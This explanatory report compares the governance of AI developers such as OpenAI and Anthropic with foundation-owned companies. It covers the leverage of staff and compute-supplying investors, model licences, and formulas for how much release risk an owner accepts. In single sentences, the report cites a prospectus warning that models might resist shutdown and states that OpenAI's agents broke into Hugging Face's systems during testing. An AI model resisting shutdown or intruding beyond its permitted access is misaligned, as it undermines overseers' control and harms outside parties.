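Danish law lets employees of all but the smallest companies elect directors, up to half the number that shareholders elect. Novo Nordisk's four employee-elected directors have the same duties and votes as the others. They kept their seats when the foundation replaced most of the board in November 2025, because the foundation had not elected them and could not vote them out. But they had no vote at the shareholders' meeting that chose their new colleagues. They also made up only a third of the board, so they could not stop the company from announcing about 9,000 job cuts in September 2025.

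Bosch's employees have more seats. Like other large German companies, Bosch has a supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers who run the business. Employees and their unions fill ten of its twenty seats. The owners still have the final say, because the chair normally comes from their side and can cast a second vote to break a tie. In September 2025 Bosch announced plans to cut about 13,000 more jobs, mostly in Germany. The employees could not prevent the cuts, but a 2023 agreement with their representatives ruled out compulsory redundancies at Bosch's German car-parts sites until the end of 2027, so the company had to rely on measures such as early retirement and voluntary departures.

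Employee-elected directors could help an AI developer in a different way, by warning its board how staff would react to a decision. They would probably have told OpenAI's board that staff would not accept Altman's dismissal without an explanation. But they might also have warned Altman, and the outside directors had kept their plan secret so that he would not find out.

Journalists at the Guardian went on strike twice in December 2024, for 48 hours each time, to oppose the sale of the Observer, its Sunday sister paper, to Tortoise Media, a much younger and smaller news company. These were their first strikes in more than fifty years. The Scott Trust and the Guardian's board approved the sale in principle between the two strikes and completed it in April 2025. The trust invested £5 million in Tortoise and kept a 9% stake.

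The strikes were costly for the journalists but did not stop the Guardian from publishing. Managers could keep the website running for two days, and everyone knew that the strikers would come back. The Scott Trust also had its endowment to draw on and no outside investors who might have panicked. Few newspapers were hiring, so the journalists could hardly threaten to leave together for a rival that would pay them the same.

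Hershey's employees and neighbours did stop a sale in 2002, but only by persuading voters and the attorney general to act for them.

### Why leaving is a stronger threat at an AI company

A strike takes away people's work for a few days, while a resignation takes it away permanently and may give it to a competitor. How much this hurts a company depends on where its value lies. A rough formula is:

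loss = company's value × share of the value that depends on current staff × fraction of staff who leave

An imaginary chocolate company is worth $40 billion. Most of its value is in brands, factories and agreements with shops, so only 10% depends on its current staff. An imaginary AI developer is worth $80 billion, of which 70% depends on its current staff. Each company then loses 90% of its employees.

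| | Chocolate maker | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Value | $40 billion | $80 billion |
| Employees | 20,000 | 770 |
| Share of value that depends on current staff | 10% | 70% |
| Loss if 90% leave | $3.6 billion | $50.4 billion |
| Loss as a share of the company's value | 9% | 63% |
| Loss for each person who leaves | $200,000 | about $73 million |

The percentages are guesses, but even if only 20% of the AI developer's value depended on its staff, each departure would cost it about $21 million, roughly a hundred times what one would cost the chocolate maker.

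Given these sums, a competitor would also have reason to make an offer. If it could use even a tenth of what the AI developer lost, it could pay each new employee $7 million and break even. Payments of that size have become more plausible since 2023. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million, though a Meta executive replied that he was exaggerating how common such offers were.

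An AI researcher who changes jobs is not allowed to take her employer's code or models, but she can take what she has learned about which experiments work, and that may save her new employer months of effort. Brands and patents, by contrast, stay with the company. A competitor that hired a chocolate factory's whole staff would not get its brand, and a chemist who leaves Novo Nordisk cannot take the patent on Wegovy with her.

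It is also much easier to organise 770 people than 20,000, especially when most of them work in the same city and use the same messaging system.

The threat of a mass departure may weaken as developers grow. OpenAI had several thousand employees by 2025, and no competitor could easily hire them all and replace their stock. More of the company's value also now comes from its customers, brand and data centre contracts. But a few dozen people who know how to run the largest training projects may still do serious damage by leaving, even if everyone else stays.

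### More chances to sell

Employees' stock is worth far more than it was in 2023. In October 2025 OpenAI let current and former staff sell about $6.6 billion of it to investors, at a valuation of $500 billion. It would have allowed more than $10 billion in sales, so many people must have chosen to keep their shares. The same thing happened at Anthropic in 2026. According to a Bloomberg report summarised in Ben's Bites' *Anthropic completes an employee tender offer at a $350B valuation*, investors wanted to buy $6 billion of stock from employees but could not get it all, because employees were keeping their shares until the company went public.

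They gained by waiting, because Anthropic's valuation had more than quadrupled to $1.5 trillion by the time of the offering. The price of each share rose by less because the company had issued new shares in the meantime.

Regular sales could make employees less likely to revolt over money. Someone who has already sold enough stock to buy a house has less to fear from a fall in the share price than someone whose entire wealth depends on next month's sale, and can also afford to resign on principle. But employees who kept their shares have more at stake than ever, and the Harvard editors' theory implies that they should be the most hostile to a costly delay.

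### What Anthropic's employees can vote on

Anthropic's plan for its listing included a class of voting stock for staff, which OpenAI's employees did not have in 2023. The preliminary prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, proposed five classes of stock, with Class E for employees other than the seven co-founders. According to NDTV Profit, Class E stock has no economic rights and carries votes only on limited matters. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes those matters as "specified protections".

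Class E does not give employees a voice in ordinary board elections. Popular AI explains that the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders can together choose every director. Anthropic's staff therefore have less formal influence over the board than staff at Novo Nordisk or Bosch, who elect directors of their own.

Their votes could matter much more in a dispute over the trust itself. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If the founders need the employees' support to do so, the employees could help them defeat trustees who wanted to slow the company down, or refuse and leave the trustees in place.

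NDTV Profit notes that the trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei itself and has to act through the directors it elects. If those directors, who are a majority of the board, dismissed him for insisting on releasing a model they thought dangerous, the employees could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did. But they might not have to, because they and the founders could use their votes against the trust instead. A vote would be less destructive than a walkout, but it would also make the trustees easier to defeat, since nobody would have to give up a job.

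Anthropic's founders are employees too, and they would lose power by leaving. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that their special Class F voting share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven remain in the company that holds it. If they were united, they would therefore have good reason to stay and fight. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's, which would take away much of the founders' influence.

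The founders also fit the editors' definition of superstakeholders. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, roughly 1.4% of the company, worth about $21 billion at the offering's valuation. Each has pledged to give away 80% of this. The pledge reduces a founder's personal gain from a higher share price, but a founder who wants to give as much as possible to charity still has a reason to want the price to rise.

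### Pressure for caution

Anthropic's history suggests that employees will not always oppose a cautious board, as OpenAI's did in 2023. Its founders left OpenAI partly over disagreements about safety. Their departure took valuable skills from OpenAI and created a competitor, but it did not make OpenAI more cautious.

In July 2026 more than 1,100 AI workers signed a letter asking for means to pace AI development. They had little reason to expect a slower pace to raise the value of any stock they owned, so the letter is evidence against the idea that equity makes nearly all employees favor speed. It is weaker evidence than a resignation would be, since signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a job. We also can't infer from it how the signatories would act if their own employer stopped while its rivals carried on.

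The companies face that last difficulty too. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as showing that the company will not slow down alone and wants the whole industry to slow down together. Employees who agree might support a joint slowdown but resist a board that tried to stop only their company.

A board that plans to hold back a model could first find out what its employees would accept. It could tell them in advance which test results would lead to a delay, and protect them from some of the financial loss, for example by promising that a planned share sale would still go ahead. OpenAI's directors did neither in 2023, and Microsoft offered the employees jobs before the board had addressed their concerns.

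## What changes when investors also supply computing power and hold rights to the models?

Microsoft could credibly offer jobs to all of OpenAI's staff in 2023 because it already ran the company's computers and had a licence to its technology. An ordinary investor who dislikes a board's decision can complain, vote or sell, but a strategic partner such as Microsoft can put pressure on the company without voting.

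Much of that pressure comes from the supply of computing power. A contract may fix the price of existing orders, but a growing developer keeps needing more, and the partner can charge a high price for the extra or sell it to someone else. The New York Times reported in October 2024 that OpenAI employees had complained about getting too little computing power from Microsoft, then the company's exclusive cloud provider.

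A partner with a licence can keep using the developer's technology even if the two companies fall out. During OpenAI's 2023 crisis, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his company had the rights and the people to continue OpenAI's work without OpenAI. A partner can also hold back its next investment. Amazon can withhold $35 billion of what it promised OpenAI until OpenAI meets certain conditions.

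Investors' powers as suppliers of computing power and holders of model rights come from contracts, which bind a company no matter who appoints its directors. The OpenAI Foundation could replace the whole board of OpenAI Group, but the new directors would inherit the same suppliers, bills and licences.

### Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, with $1 billion. OpenAI announced that it would make Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider and that it intended to license some of its "pre-AGI" technology to Microsoft. The companies have since changed the terms several times.

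| Date | Microsoft's licence | What AGI would change, and who decides | Where OpenAI gets and sells computing services |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2024 | Technology short of AGI | Microsoft gets no rights to AGI; the nonprofit's board decides | Microsoft's cloud, Azure, with few exceptions |
| January 2025 | Runs to 2030 | No announced change | Microsoft may match any rival's offer to supply new capacity |
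| October 2025 | Models and products to 2032, even after AGI; research methods to 2030 at the latest | AGI ends revenue payments and access to research methods; an expert panel must confirm it | OpenAI may buy computing power anywhere, but must sell some products only on Azure |
| April 2026 | Models and products to 2032, no longer exclusive | Revenue payments continue regardless | Any cloud, though products normally reach Azure first |

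The clause on artificial general intelligence (AGI) was originally the nonprofit's strongest protection against Microsoft. OpenAI said on its website in 2023 that the nonprofit's board would determine when the company had reached AGI, and that Microsoft's licence and other commercial rights would not cover AGI systems. In principle, a board that owned almost none of the company could therefore withhold the company's most important technology from its largest investor.

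The board might have found it difficult to declare AGI in practice. The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had also agreed on a financial test that required OpenAI's technology to be capable of earning about $100 billion in profits for its investors. A declaration would also have put the board in conflict with Microsoft, which supplied nearly all of OpenAI's computing power. Microsoft could have sued over the definition of AGI, and OpenAI would have had to keep its service running during the lawsuit.

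OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring ended its board's power to decide by itself whether the company had achieved AGI. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any AGI declaration by OpenAI. Even after verification, Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, with what the companies called appropriate safety guardrails. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right to match rival suppliers' offers.

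OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) published the current terms in matching statements on 27 April 2026. OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud provider, but it must still offer them first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot provide the necessary capabilities and chooses not to. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue until 2030, up to a total cap, and Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

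Quartz (2026) cites a CNBC report that puts OpenAI's payments at 20% of its revenue. If that percentage applies to all of OpenAI's quarterly revenue of about $10 billion, the payments would be about $2 billion a quarter. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft's products and contracts, concludes that the old AGI condition is gone, because the payments no longer depend on OpenAI's technological progress. The companies did not announce whether the expert panel still has any role in Microsoft's access to research methods.

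OpenAI's gains from these changes are mostly commercial. It no longer depends on one cloud company, and investors seem to have thought this mattered, since Microsoft's shares fell about 3% on the news, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*. But the same restructuring that confirmed the Foundation's right to appoint every director also removed its power to cut Microsoft off from the most advanced models.

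If the Foundation's safety committee stopped OpenAI from releasing a model, the companies' statements don't make clear whether Microsoft could still put that model, or a version of it, into its own products. Microsoft would have other reasons to hesitate, including its own safety rules and the risk of a lawsuit. But the committee's authority covers OpenAI, and a promise to Microsoft may limit what OpenAI can refuse.

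Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who refused to sign OpenAI's non-criticism agreement, told the New York Times about the test in 2024. Microsoft first denied it, then confirmed it. The test was small and did no known harm, but OpenAI's directors could not have relied on their votes to prevent it.

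The revenue payments also affect Microsoft's attitude to delay. If OpenAI held back a profitable model for a year, Microsoft might eventually collect the same total, because the payments are capped. But if the payments ended in 2030 before reaching the cap, Microsoft would never recover what it lost to the delay.

### Amazon and Nvidia at OpenAI

OpenAI sought other partners without waiting for Microsoft's permission. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion, and OpenAI planned to use two gigawatts of Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. OpenAI also agreed to expand an existing $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business by $100 billion over eight years. According to Directions on Microsoft, Microsoft suggested it might dispute the deal but took no legal action, and the April 2026 terms then settled the matter.

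Nvidia designs most of the chips that OpenAI uses. In September 2025 it signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI brought each gigawatt of Nvidia's systems into use. These terms would have rewarded OpenAI for building quickly. If the Foundation had made the company pause construction, it would also have stopped Nvidia's next payment.

The companies did not turn that letter into a final contract. According to press reports, Nvidia instead put $30 billion into the funding round that OpenAI closed in March 2026. At the round's final valuation, this would be about 3.5% of the company. A stake that size gives Nvidia little say in a shareholder vote, but OpenAI would find it much harder to replace Nvidia's chips than its money.

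### Anthropic's partners and their non-voting shares

Anthropic has spread its business among more partners. Its October 2026 prospectus describes the large cloud companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. The table combines the prospectus figures with the stakes Amazon and Google expected to hold after the listing.

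| Partner | Stake | Money invested | Further investment promised | Computing power Anthropic must buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.7% | about $18 billion | up to $15 billion, on conditions | at least $110 billion by 2036 |
| Google | 13.7% | about $23 billion | $20 billion, tied to performance targets | at least $114.5 billion by 2033 |
| Microsoft | not disclosed | not disclosed in full | part of the $26 billion private sale | at least $44.9 billion by 2033 |
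| Nvidia | not disclosed | not disclosed in full | part of the $26 billion private sale | none directly; Anthropic rents its chips from other companies |

In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia announced that it would invest up to $10 billion. Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft's Azure.

Anthropic limits these partners' votes through its Class N shares, which are unrelated to OpenAI's Class N. Each Anthropic Class N share gives its owner the same claim to profits and sale proceeds as an ordinary Class A share, but no vote in general shareholder matters. Delaware law normally gives the owners of such shares a vote only on changes that would harm their class.

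Class N shares become Class A shares, with one vote each, when Amazon or Google sells them to an unrelated buyer. They don't convert before such a sale, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). The shares can therefore trade at full value, but Amazon cannot gain votes by transferring them to a subsidiary. More votes in public hands would not threaten the founders' majority, because their special share always has 50.1% of the general vote.

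Amazon owns 33.9% of Anthropic's Class N shares, a stake equal to 14.7% of the whole company. Class N shares, which carry no ordinary vote, must therefore make up about 43% of Anthropic's equity (14.7 ÷ 33.9).

The effect on general votes is smaller than this suggests, because the founders already have a majority. If Amazon and Google had held ordinary shares instead, they would have had 28.4% of the votes that the founders do not control:

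28.4% × 49.9% = 14.2% of the general vote

They could not have outvoted the founders with that, but they might have mattered much more in a dispute between the founders or in a stockholder vote to change the trust. Class N removes that possibility for as long as they keep the shares.

Ownership caps add some protection. Amazon could own 23.8% of Anthropic if it converted all its notes into stock, but it "has elected not to waive" its cap, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Infobae gives this cap as 12%, which must be measured differently from the 14.7% Amazon already holds. Google's cap is 14.99%.

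Amazon has no vote on whether Anthropic releases a model, but Amazon's managers can decide what to charge for extra capacity and whether Anthropic has met the conditions for Amazon's next investment, within whatever limits the supply contracts set. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust does not control these decisions.

The cloud companies also sell Claude, Anthropic's model, to their own customers. They bill the customers, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic. According to Hindustan Times, these sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue between January and June 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic warns investors that the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms and could favour their own models. If Anthropic's board offended one of these companies, Anthropic might lose some of its customers even if it kept its computing power.

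Microsoft has a licence to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but none of Anthropic's partners is known to have a similar long-term licence to Anthropic's technology. They seem weaker than Microsoft in this respect, because a cloud company that falls out with Anthropic could lose the right to sell new versions of Claude.

Amazon and Google would also gain less power over Anthropic by withholding money. The $35 billion they had conditionally promised is about 13% of the roughly $264 billion that Anthropic had available after its listing, so the company could manage without it for a while. OpenAI would need Amazon's money much more, because the $35 billion Amazon has promised it is more than twice what OpenAI had raised by mid-November in that month's round.

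### When an investment comes back as sales

Critics call some of these arrangements circular, because the partner gets back part of its investment when the developer pays for computing power. Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of stock in a developer, and the developer spends $8 billion of that money on the cloud company's services over the next two years. Those services cost the cloud company $5 billion to provide.

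| Event | Effect on the cloud company's cash | What appears in its accounts |
|---|---|---|
| It buys stock in the developer | −$10 billion | An investment worth $10 billion |
| The developer pays for computing power | +$8 billion | Revenue of $8 billion |
| It pays for chips, electricity and staff | −$5 billion | Costs of $5 billion |
| Total | −$7 billion | A $3 billion profit and the original stock |

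The cloud company has paid a net $7 billion for $10 billion of stock, and its sales have grown by $8 billion. If a new investor then buys into the developer at twice the share price, the cloud company can record a $10 billion gain. It would then have reported $13 billion of pre-tax profit, though the developer had sold nothing to the public.

This arrangement is not necessarily improper. The computers are real, and the developer may use them to build a model that earns far more than $8 billion. But a reader of the cloud company's accounts could mistake revenue funded by the company's own investment for outside demand. If the developer failed, the cloud company would also lose a customer and the value of its stock in the developer at the same time.

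Investors' gains on paper can be large. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains from Anthropic, including $12.3 billion from a higher valuation after a funding round, according to Fortune (2026). The total is nearly as much as Amazon had invested in Anthropic by October.

Calling this spending "circular", however, can exaggerate how much of it the partners fund themselves. Amazon had invested about $18 billion in Anthropic by October, or 16% of the $110 billion that Anthropic must spend with it. Google had invested $23 billion, about 20% of Anthropic's minimum spending with Google. Even if both companies invested everything they had promised, the figures would be about 30% for Amazon and 38% for Google. Most of the money will have to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors.

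Under these arrangements, partners earn money from a developer's stock and from its purchases, so they have two reasons to want it to grow. A partner might object if the board decided to hold back a model. But Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft are fixed, so they would lose fewer sales from a short delay than if Anthropic paid only for what it used. A delay long enough to leave Anthropic unable to pay would be a greater risk to them.

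Google has taken on some of this risk directly. Mint reports that Google has guaranteed $19 billion of Anthropic's lease payments to TeraWulf, which will supply data centre space in Kentucky. If Anthropic became insolvent, Google would pay the remaining rent or a termination fee. Google's backing can help Anthropic borrow more cheaply than it could alone, but future landlords may want the same guarantee.

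### Hershey's licence for Kit Kat

The older foundation-owned companies also buy from powerful suppliers, but those suppliers rarely own part of the company or have rights to its main products. Hershey buys cocoa products from outside companies, and about 70% of the world's cocoa beans come from West Africa, so a bad harvest there can raise its costs sharply. But cocoa growers have no licence to make Hershey's chocolate. Suppliers have bought stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, while Novo Nordisk's foundation acquired one of the company's suppliers, Catalent, through its investment company.

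Hershey's closest parallel to an AI licence is the Kit Kat chocolate bar, which it makes and sells in the United States but does not own. Rowntree gave Hershey the American rights in 1970, and Nestlé took over the agreement when it bought Rowntree in 1988. According to Hershey's annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*), the licence's requirement is a minimum number of sales, which Hershey exceeded. Hershey can extend its rights on a long-term basis.

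Under the agreement, Nestlé can take back the American rights if control of Hershey changes hands, as Just Food reported when the Hershey Trust was trying to sell the company in 2002. A Nestlé spokesman said he believed even a purchase by Hershey's own managers would trigger the clause, according to FoodNavigator's *Catching the KitKat* (2002). An analyst quoted there put Kit Kat's sales at about $300 million, or 7% of Hershey's total.

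Just Food suggested that the clause might discourage Nestlé's rivals from bidding, but Wrigley still offered $12.5 billion. In 2016, Mondelez wanted to buy Hershey for $23 billion. The Wall Street Journal reported that losing Kit Kat would reduce Hershey's value by $3 billion, a figure repeated in Business Standard's *Have a break*. That was 13% of the bid, enough to affect the price but probably not enough to prevent a sale by itself.

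The Kit Kat licence is a poor precedent for OpenAI because it works differently from Microsoft's. Nestlé can take back its brand only if Hershey gets a new controlling owner, which gives the Hershey Trust another reason not to sell. In an ordinary dispute between the trust and Hershey's managers, Nestlé has no reason to get involved and no power to help either side. Microsoft's licence applies whether or not the OpenAI Foundation remains in control.

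Hershey also holds rights to use another company's product, whereas OpenAI has given another company rights to use its own. Hershey does license its own brands to others, but mainly for side products such as baking ingredients and flavoured milk. A real parallel would be a shareholder that supplied most of Hershey's factories and could keep making its chocolate for years after their relationship broke down.

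Hershey's reliance on the wholesaler McLane is a better parallel to Anthropic's dependence on cloud companies for sales. McLane accounted for about 27% of Hershey's sales in 2025 and is the main distributor of its products to Walmart. McLane could hurt Hershey by refusing to carry its chocolate, but it does not also supply Hershey's factories, and Hershey has many other ways to reach shops.

### Can several suppliers keep one another in check?

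A developer with several suppliers can respond to one partner's threat by moving work to another. OpenAI can do this much more easily than it could in 2023. It has agreed to spend $250 billion with Microsoft, $138 billion with Amazon and up to $22.4 billion with the cloud company CoreWeave, and it reportedly signed a $300 billion contract with Oracle. If these contracts go ahead as announced, Microsoft, which was once OpenAI's only cloud provider, would have about 35% of the total.

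Anthropic's contracts look even more diverse. Tom's Hardware lists nine computing arrangements from the October prospectus, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft account for only 31% of Anthropic's obligations, according to Mint. But the 31% leaves out the machines Anthropic leases from Broadcom, which use chips that Google designed. Grouping the contracts by chip designer gives a different result, using the midpoint wherever Anthropic gave a range.

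| Chip designer | Companies supplying the capacity | Approximate value | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Google, Broadcom and other providers | $413 billion | 52% |
| Nvidia | SpaceXAI, Microsoft, Nscale and Lambda | $251 billion | 32% |
| Amazon | Amazon | $110 billion | 14% |
| AMD | AMD | $20 billion | under 3% |

These figures are rough because they mix minimum payments, maximum payments and estimates, and Amazon's data centres also contain other companies' chips. But they suggest that Anthropic depends on Google more than Google's 13.7% stake or its own cloud contract indicates. Engineers can move a model from Google's chips to Nvidia's or Amazon's, which Anthropic already uses, but they have to adapt the software, and the new supplier needs spare chips.

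A second supplier is little help in a dispute with the first if it has no spare capacity, and spare capacity may be hard to find. Anthropic told investors that customers have consistently wanted more computing power than it had available. When it runs short, it buys extra capacity for short periods, usually at a higher price.

Long contracts offer some protection. Anthropic's agreement with Amazon lasts ten years, about twice as long as most cloud contracts. Amazon has also built a data centre in Indiana only for Anthropic, using Amazon's own chips, and might struggle to find another customer for it. But Corey Quinn, an economist who specialises in cloud spending, told reporters he was almost certain that the companies would renegotiate the contract long before it ended. Anthropic would be negotiating from a weak position if it had just upset Amazon, unless its other suppliers could take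 over the work.

The agreement with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gives much less protection. Tom's Hardware reports that either side can cancel it with 90 days' notice once its initial periods end in January and March 2027. At full delivery, Anthropic would pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month, roughly twice Anthropic's average total monthly computing bill in the first half of 2026. SpaceXAI also develops rival models, so it might cancel for reasons unrelated to Anthropic's payments. Anthropic's trustees would then have three months to find a replacement or accept less capacity.

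Having several suppliers therefore helps a developer against a partner that acts alone, but it helps less when all the partners want the same thing. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia compete with one another, but they all own stock in Anthropic and make money when it buys more computing power. If Anthropic's board announced a two-year halt, each of them could ask for higher prices or better guarantees without coordinating with the others.

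These investors might not all oppose such a halt, however. Google and Microsoft have large businesses that a serious AI accident could damage, and both develop models that might win customers while Anthropic waited. Their interests are harder to predict than those of an investor who owns only Anthropic stock. The Hershey Trust has rarely had to predict its suppliers' interests, but directors appointed by AI developers' foundations and trusts will have to do so before any costly delay.

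## Does foundation control suit harms that fall on the whole of society?

A board should accept a costly delay only to prevent something worse. The worst accidents with AI would mainly hurt people who were never the company's investors, employees or customers. The older foundations have seldom had to think about such people. For example, if Hershey's trustees run their company badly, a school loses income and a Pennsylvania town loses jobs, and if the Scott Trust fails, Britain loses the Guardian.

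AI developers describe much larger dangers. Anthropic gave 93 of the 335 pages in its October 2026 filing to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Its models might resist being shut down or help someone build weapons. As Anthropic relies more on its models to build their successors, a flaw could also pass from one model to the next and would be hard to detect.

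These warnings are not forecasts, since companies list risks partly so that shareholders cannot complain later that they weren't warned. Jay Ritter, who studies stock-market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists are common. But few companies include human extinction, and Anthropic had commercial reasons to leave it out. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the danger.

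### A harm that Bosch helped to cause

Foundation-owned companies have sometimes hurt strangers too. Bosch supplied engine-control units and software to Volkswagen, which sold diesel cars that ran much cleaner in official tests than on the road. A team led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated in 2017 that the extra pollution from Volkswagen cars sold in Germany between 2008 and 2015 would cause about 1,200 early deaths in Europe.

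In 2019 prosecutors in Stuttgart fined Bosch €90 million for negligent supervision, though they found that the carmakers' employees had taken the initiative. Bosch had already agreed to pay $327.5 million to settle American claims, without admitting liability. The two payments together came to about half a percent of one year's sales.

Bosch was involved in the scandal even though it has no outside investors demanding quick profits and the trust that controls it is supposed to think about the long term. This is only one case, and Bosch was a supplier, not the main culprit, but it is a reason to doubt that patient ownership alone makes a company careful about people outside it.

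### How much risk is worth taking?

An example with invented figures shows why an owner's interests matter so much when the possible harm is large. A developer is about to release a model that will earn it *G* = $50 billion if all goes well. If the release ends in disaster, the owners can lose at most the company's value, *E* = $1 trillion, because shareholders aren't liable for a company's debts. Society as a whole, including the owners, could lose *H* = $100 trillion. The probability of disaster is *p*.

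An owner who cares only about profit should release the model if the expected gain is greater than the expected loss:

(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *E*, which means *p* < *G* ÷ (*G* + *E*) = 50 ÷ 1,050, or about 4.8%

An owner who counts everybody's losses replaces *E* with *H*:

*p* < *G* ÷ (*G* + *H*) = 50 ÷ 100,050, or about 0.05%

The profit-seeking owner therefore accepts a risk about 95 times as high. If the real risk is 1%, the two owners reach opposite decisions:

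| | Expected gain | Expected loss | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner who counts only profit | $49.5 billion | $10 billion | +$39.5 billion |
| Owner who counts all harm | $49.5 billion | $1,000 billion | −$950.5 billion |

This calculation leaves out the benefit to the model's users. If users gained another $450 billion, the total gain would be $500 billion and the second threshold would rise to about 0.5%, which is still only about a tenth of what the profit-seeking owner would accept.

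Now suppose a foundation owns 28% of the developer and spends its dividends on a school. It receives 28% of the gain and bears 28% of the owners' loss, so the 28% cancels out:

0.28*G* ÷ (0.28*G* + 0.28*E*) = *G* ÷ (*G* + *E*)

The foundation's threshold is the same 4.8%, no matter how small its stake is or how generous its trustees are. The trustees have a duty to the pupils, who would suffer if the dividends stopped, but no similar duty to a stranger whom the product might injure.

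Such a foundation might be more cautious than other investors because it depends on one company. If its trustees think losing a dollar is twice as bad as gaining one is good, their threshold falls to 2.4%, which is still nearly 50 times the threshold of someone who counts all harm. A pension fund with shares in thousands of companies might be more careful than the foundation, since a $100 trillion disaster would also ruin its other investments.

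The missions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's controlling bodies include the people whom AI might harm, which gives them a reason to choose the stricter threshold. A foundation that controls a company only to fund its charity has no such reason. However, the OpenAI Foundation has a large holding of OpenAI stock as well as a mission to protect the public. Not For Private Gain warns that the foundation's warrant could bias its safety committee's judgement about releases. Anthropic's trustees do not face this conflict of interest because their trust has no financial stake in the company.

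### If a rival would release it anyway

Holding back a dangerous model does little good if a competitor soon releases one just like it. If rivals would cause the same harm with probability *q*, restraint prevents only the fraction 1 − *q* of it. The threshold for an owner who counts all harm then becomes:

*p* < *G* ÷ (*G* + (1 − *q*) × *H*)

| Chance that rivals cause the same harm | Harm that restraint would prevent | Highest acceptable risk |
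|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 trillion | 0.05% |
| 50% | $50 trillion | 0.1% |
| 90% | $10 trillion | 0.5% |
| 99% | $1 trillion | 4.8% |

When *q* is 99%, an owner who cares about all of humanity accepts the same risk as one who cares only about profit. A great deal of the company's money therefore depends on the estimate of *q*, which its own managers will usually make.

Fried and Reiter make the same argument without the mathematics. They accept that guardians inside AI companies could benefit society, because AI changes quickly and governments have limited ability to regulate it. But they think guardians at one or two firms would achieve little, since "unguarded" firms would quickly take the profitable opportunities that the guarded ones gave up. They also predict that few companies will choose to install guardians whom investors cannot remove.

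Their argument works better for some harms than for others. If several developers are about to sell models that can help design a weapon, one company's restraint may change very little. But when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the intrusion resulted from OpenAI's own testing, and stopping that test would have prevented it whatever its rivals did. A leading company can also gain time by waiting. If its nearest rival is a year behind, a year's delay gives everyone time to prepare defences, even if the rival eventually releases the same thing.

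Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safety rules, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

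The new rule makes sense under the formula, because *q* is lower when a company is far ahead. But under the old pledge nobody had to guess what competitors would do, an advantage the formula leaves out. A company under commercial pressure can now argue that its lead is too small for a pause to help. The change also gives each company less reason to trust that its rivals would stop.

The policy does give the trustees a part in this judgement. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. When the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds little to the risks other developers already create, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report. This is a sensible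 place for the trustees to have a veto, although they would need to know a lot about competitors' unreleased models to use it well.

They are likely to hear the argument often. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI.

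In its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI made a more unusual promise to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares its values, takes safety seriously and is close to building artificial general intelligence first. If developers kept such promises, fewer of them would be racing at the most dangerous stage. The attorneys general made OpenAI Group adopt the Charter as its guide to carrying out the mission. But Not For Private Gain points out that the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would have to be to bind the company legally.

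### What the attorneys general required of OpenAI

The directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation may weigh a safety risk against the profit from taking it. In a signed memorandum, the California Attorney General (2025) barred OpenAI Group's directors from doing so. On safety and security issues, they must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The rule is in the Group's certificate of incorporation because Delaware law lets a company use that document to change what its directors may do.

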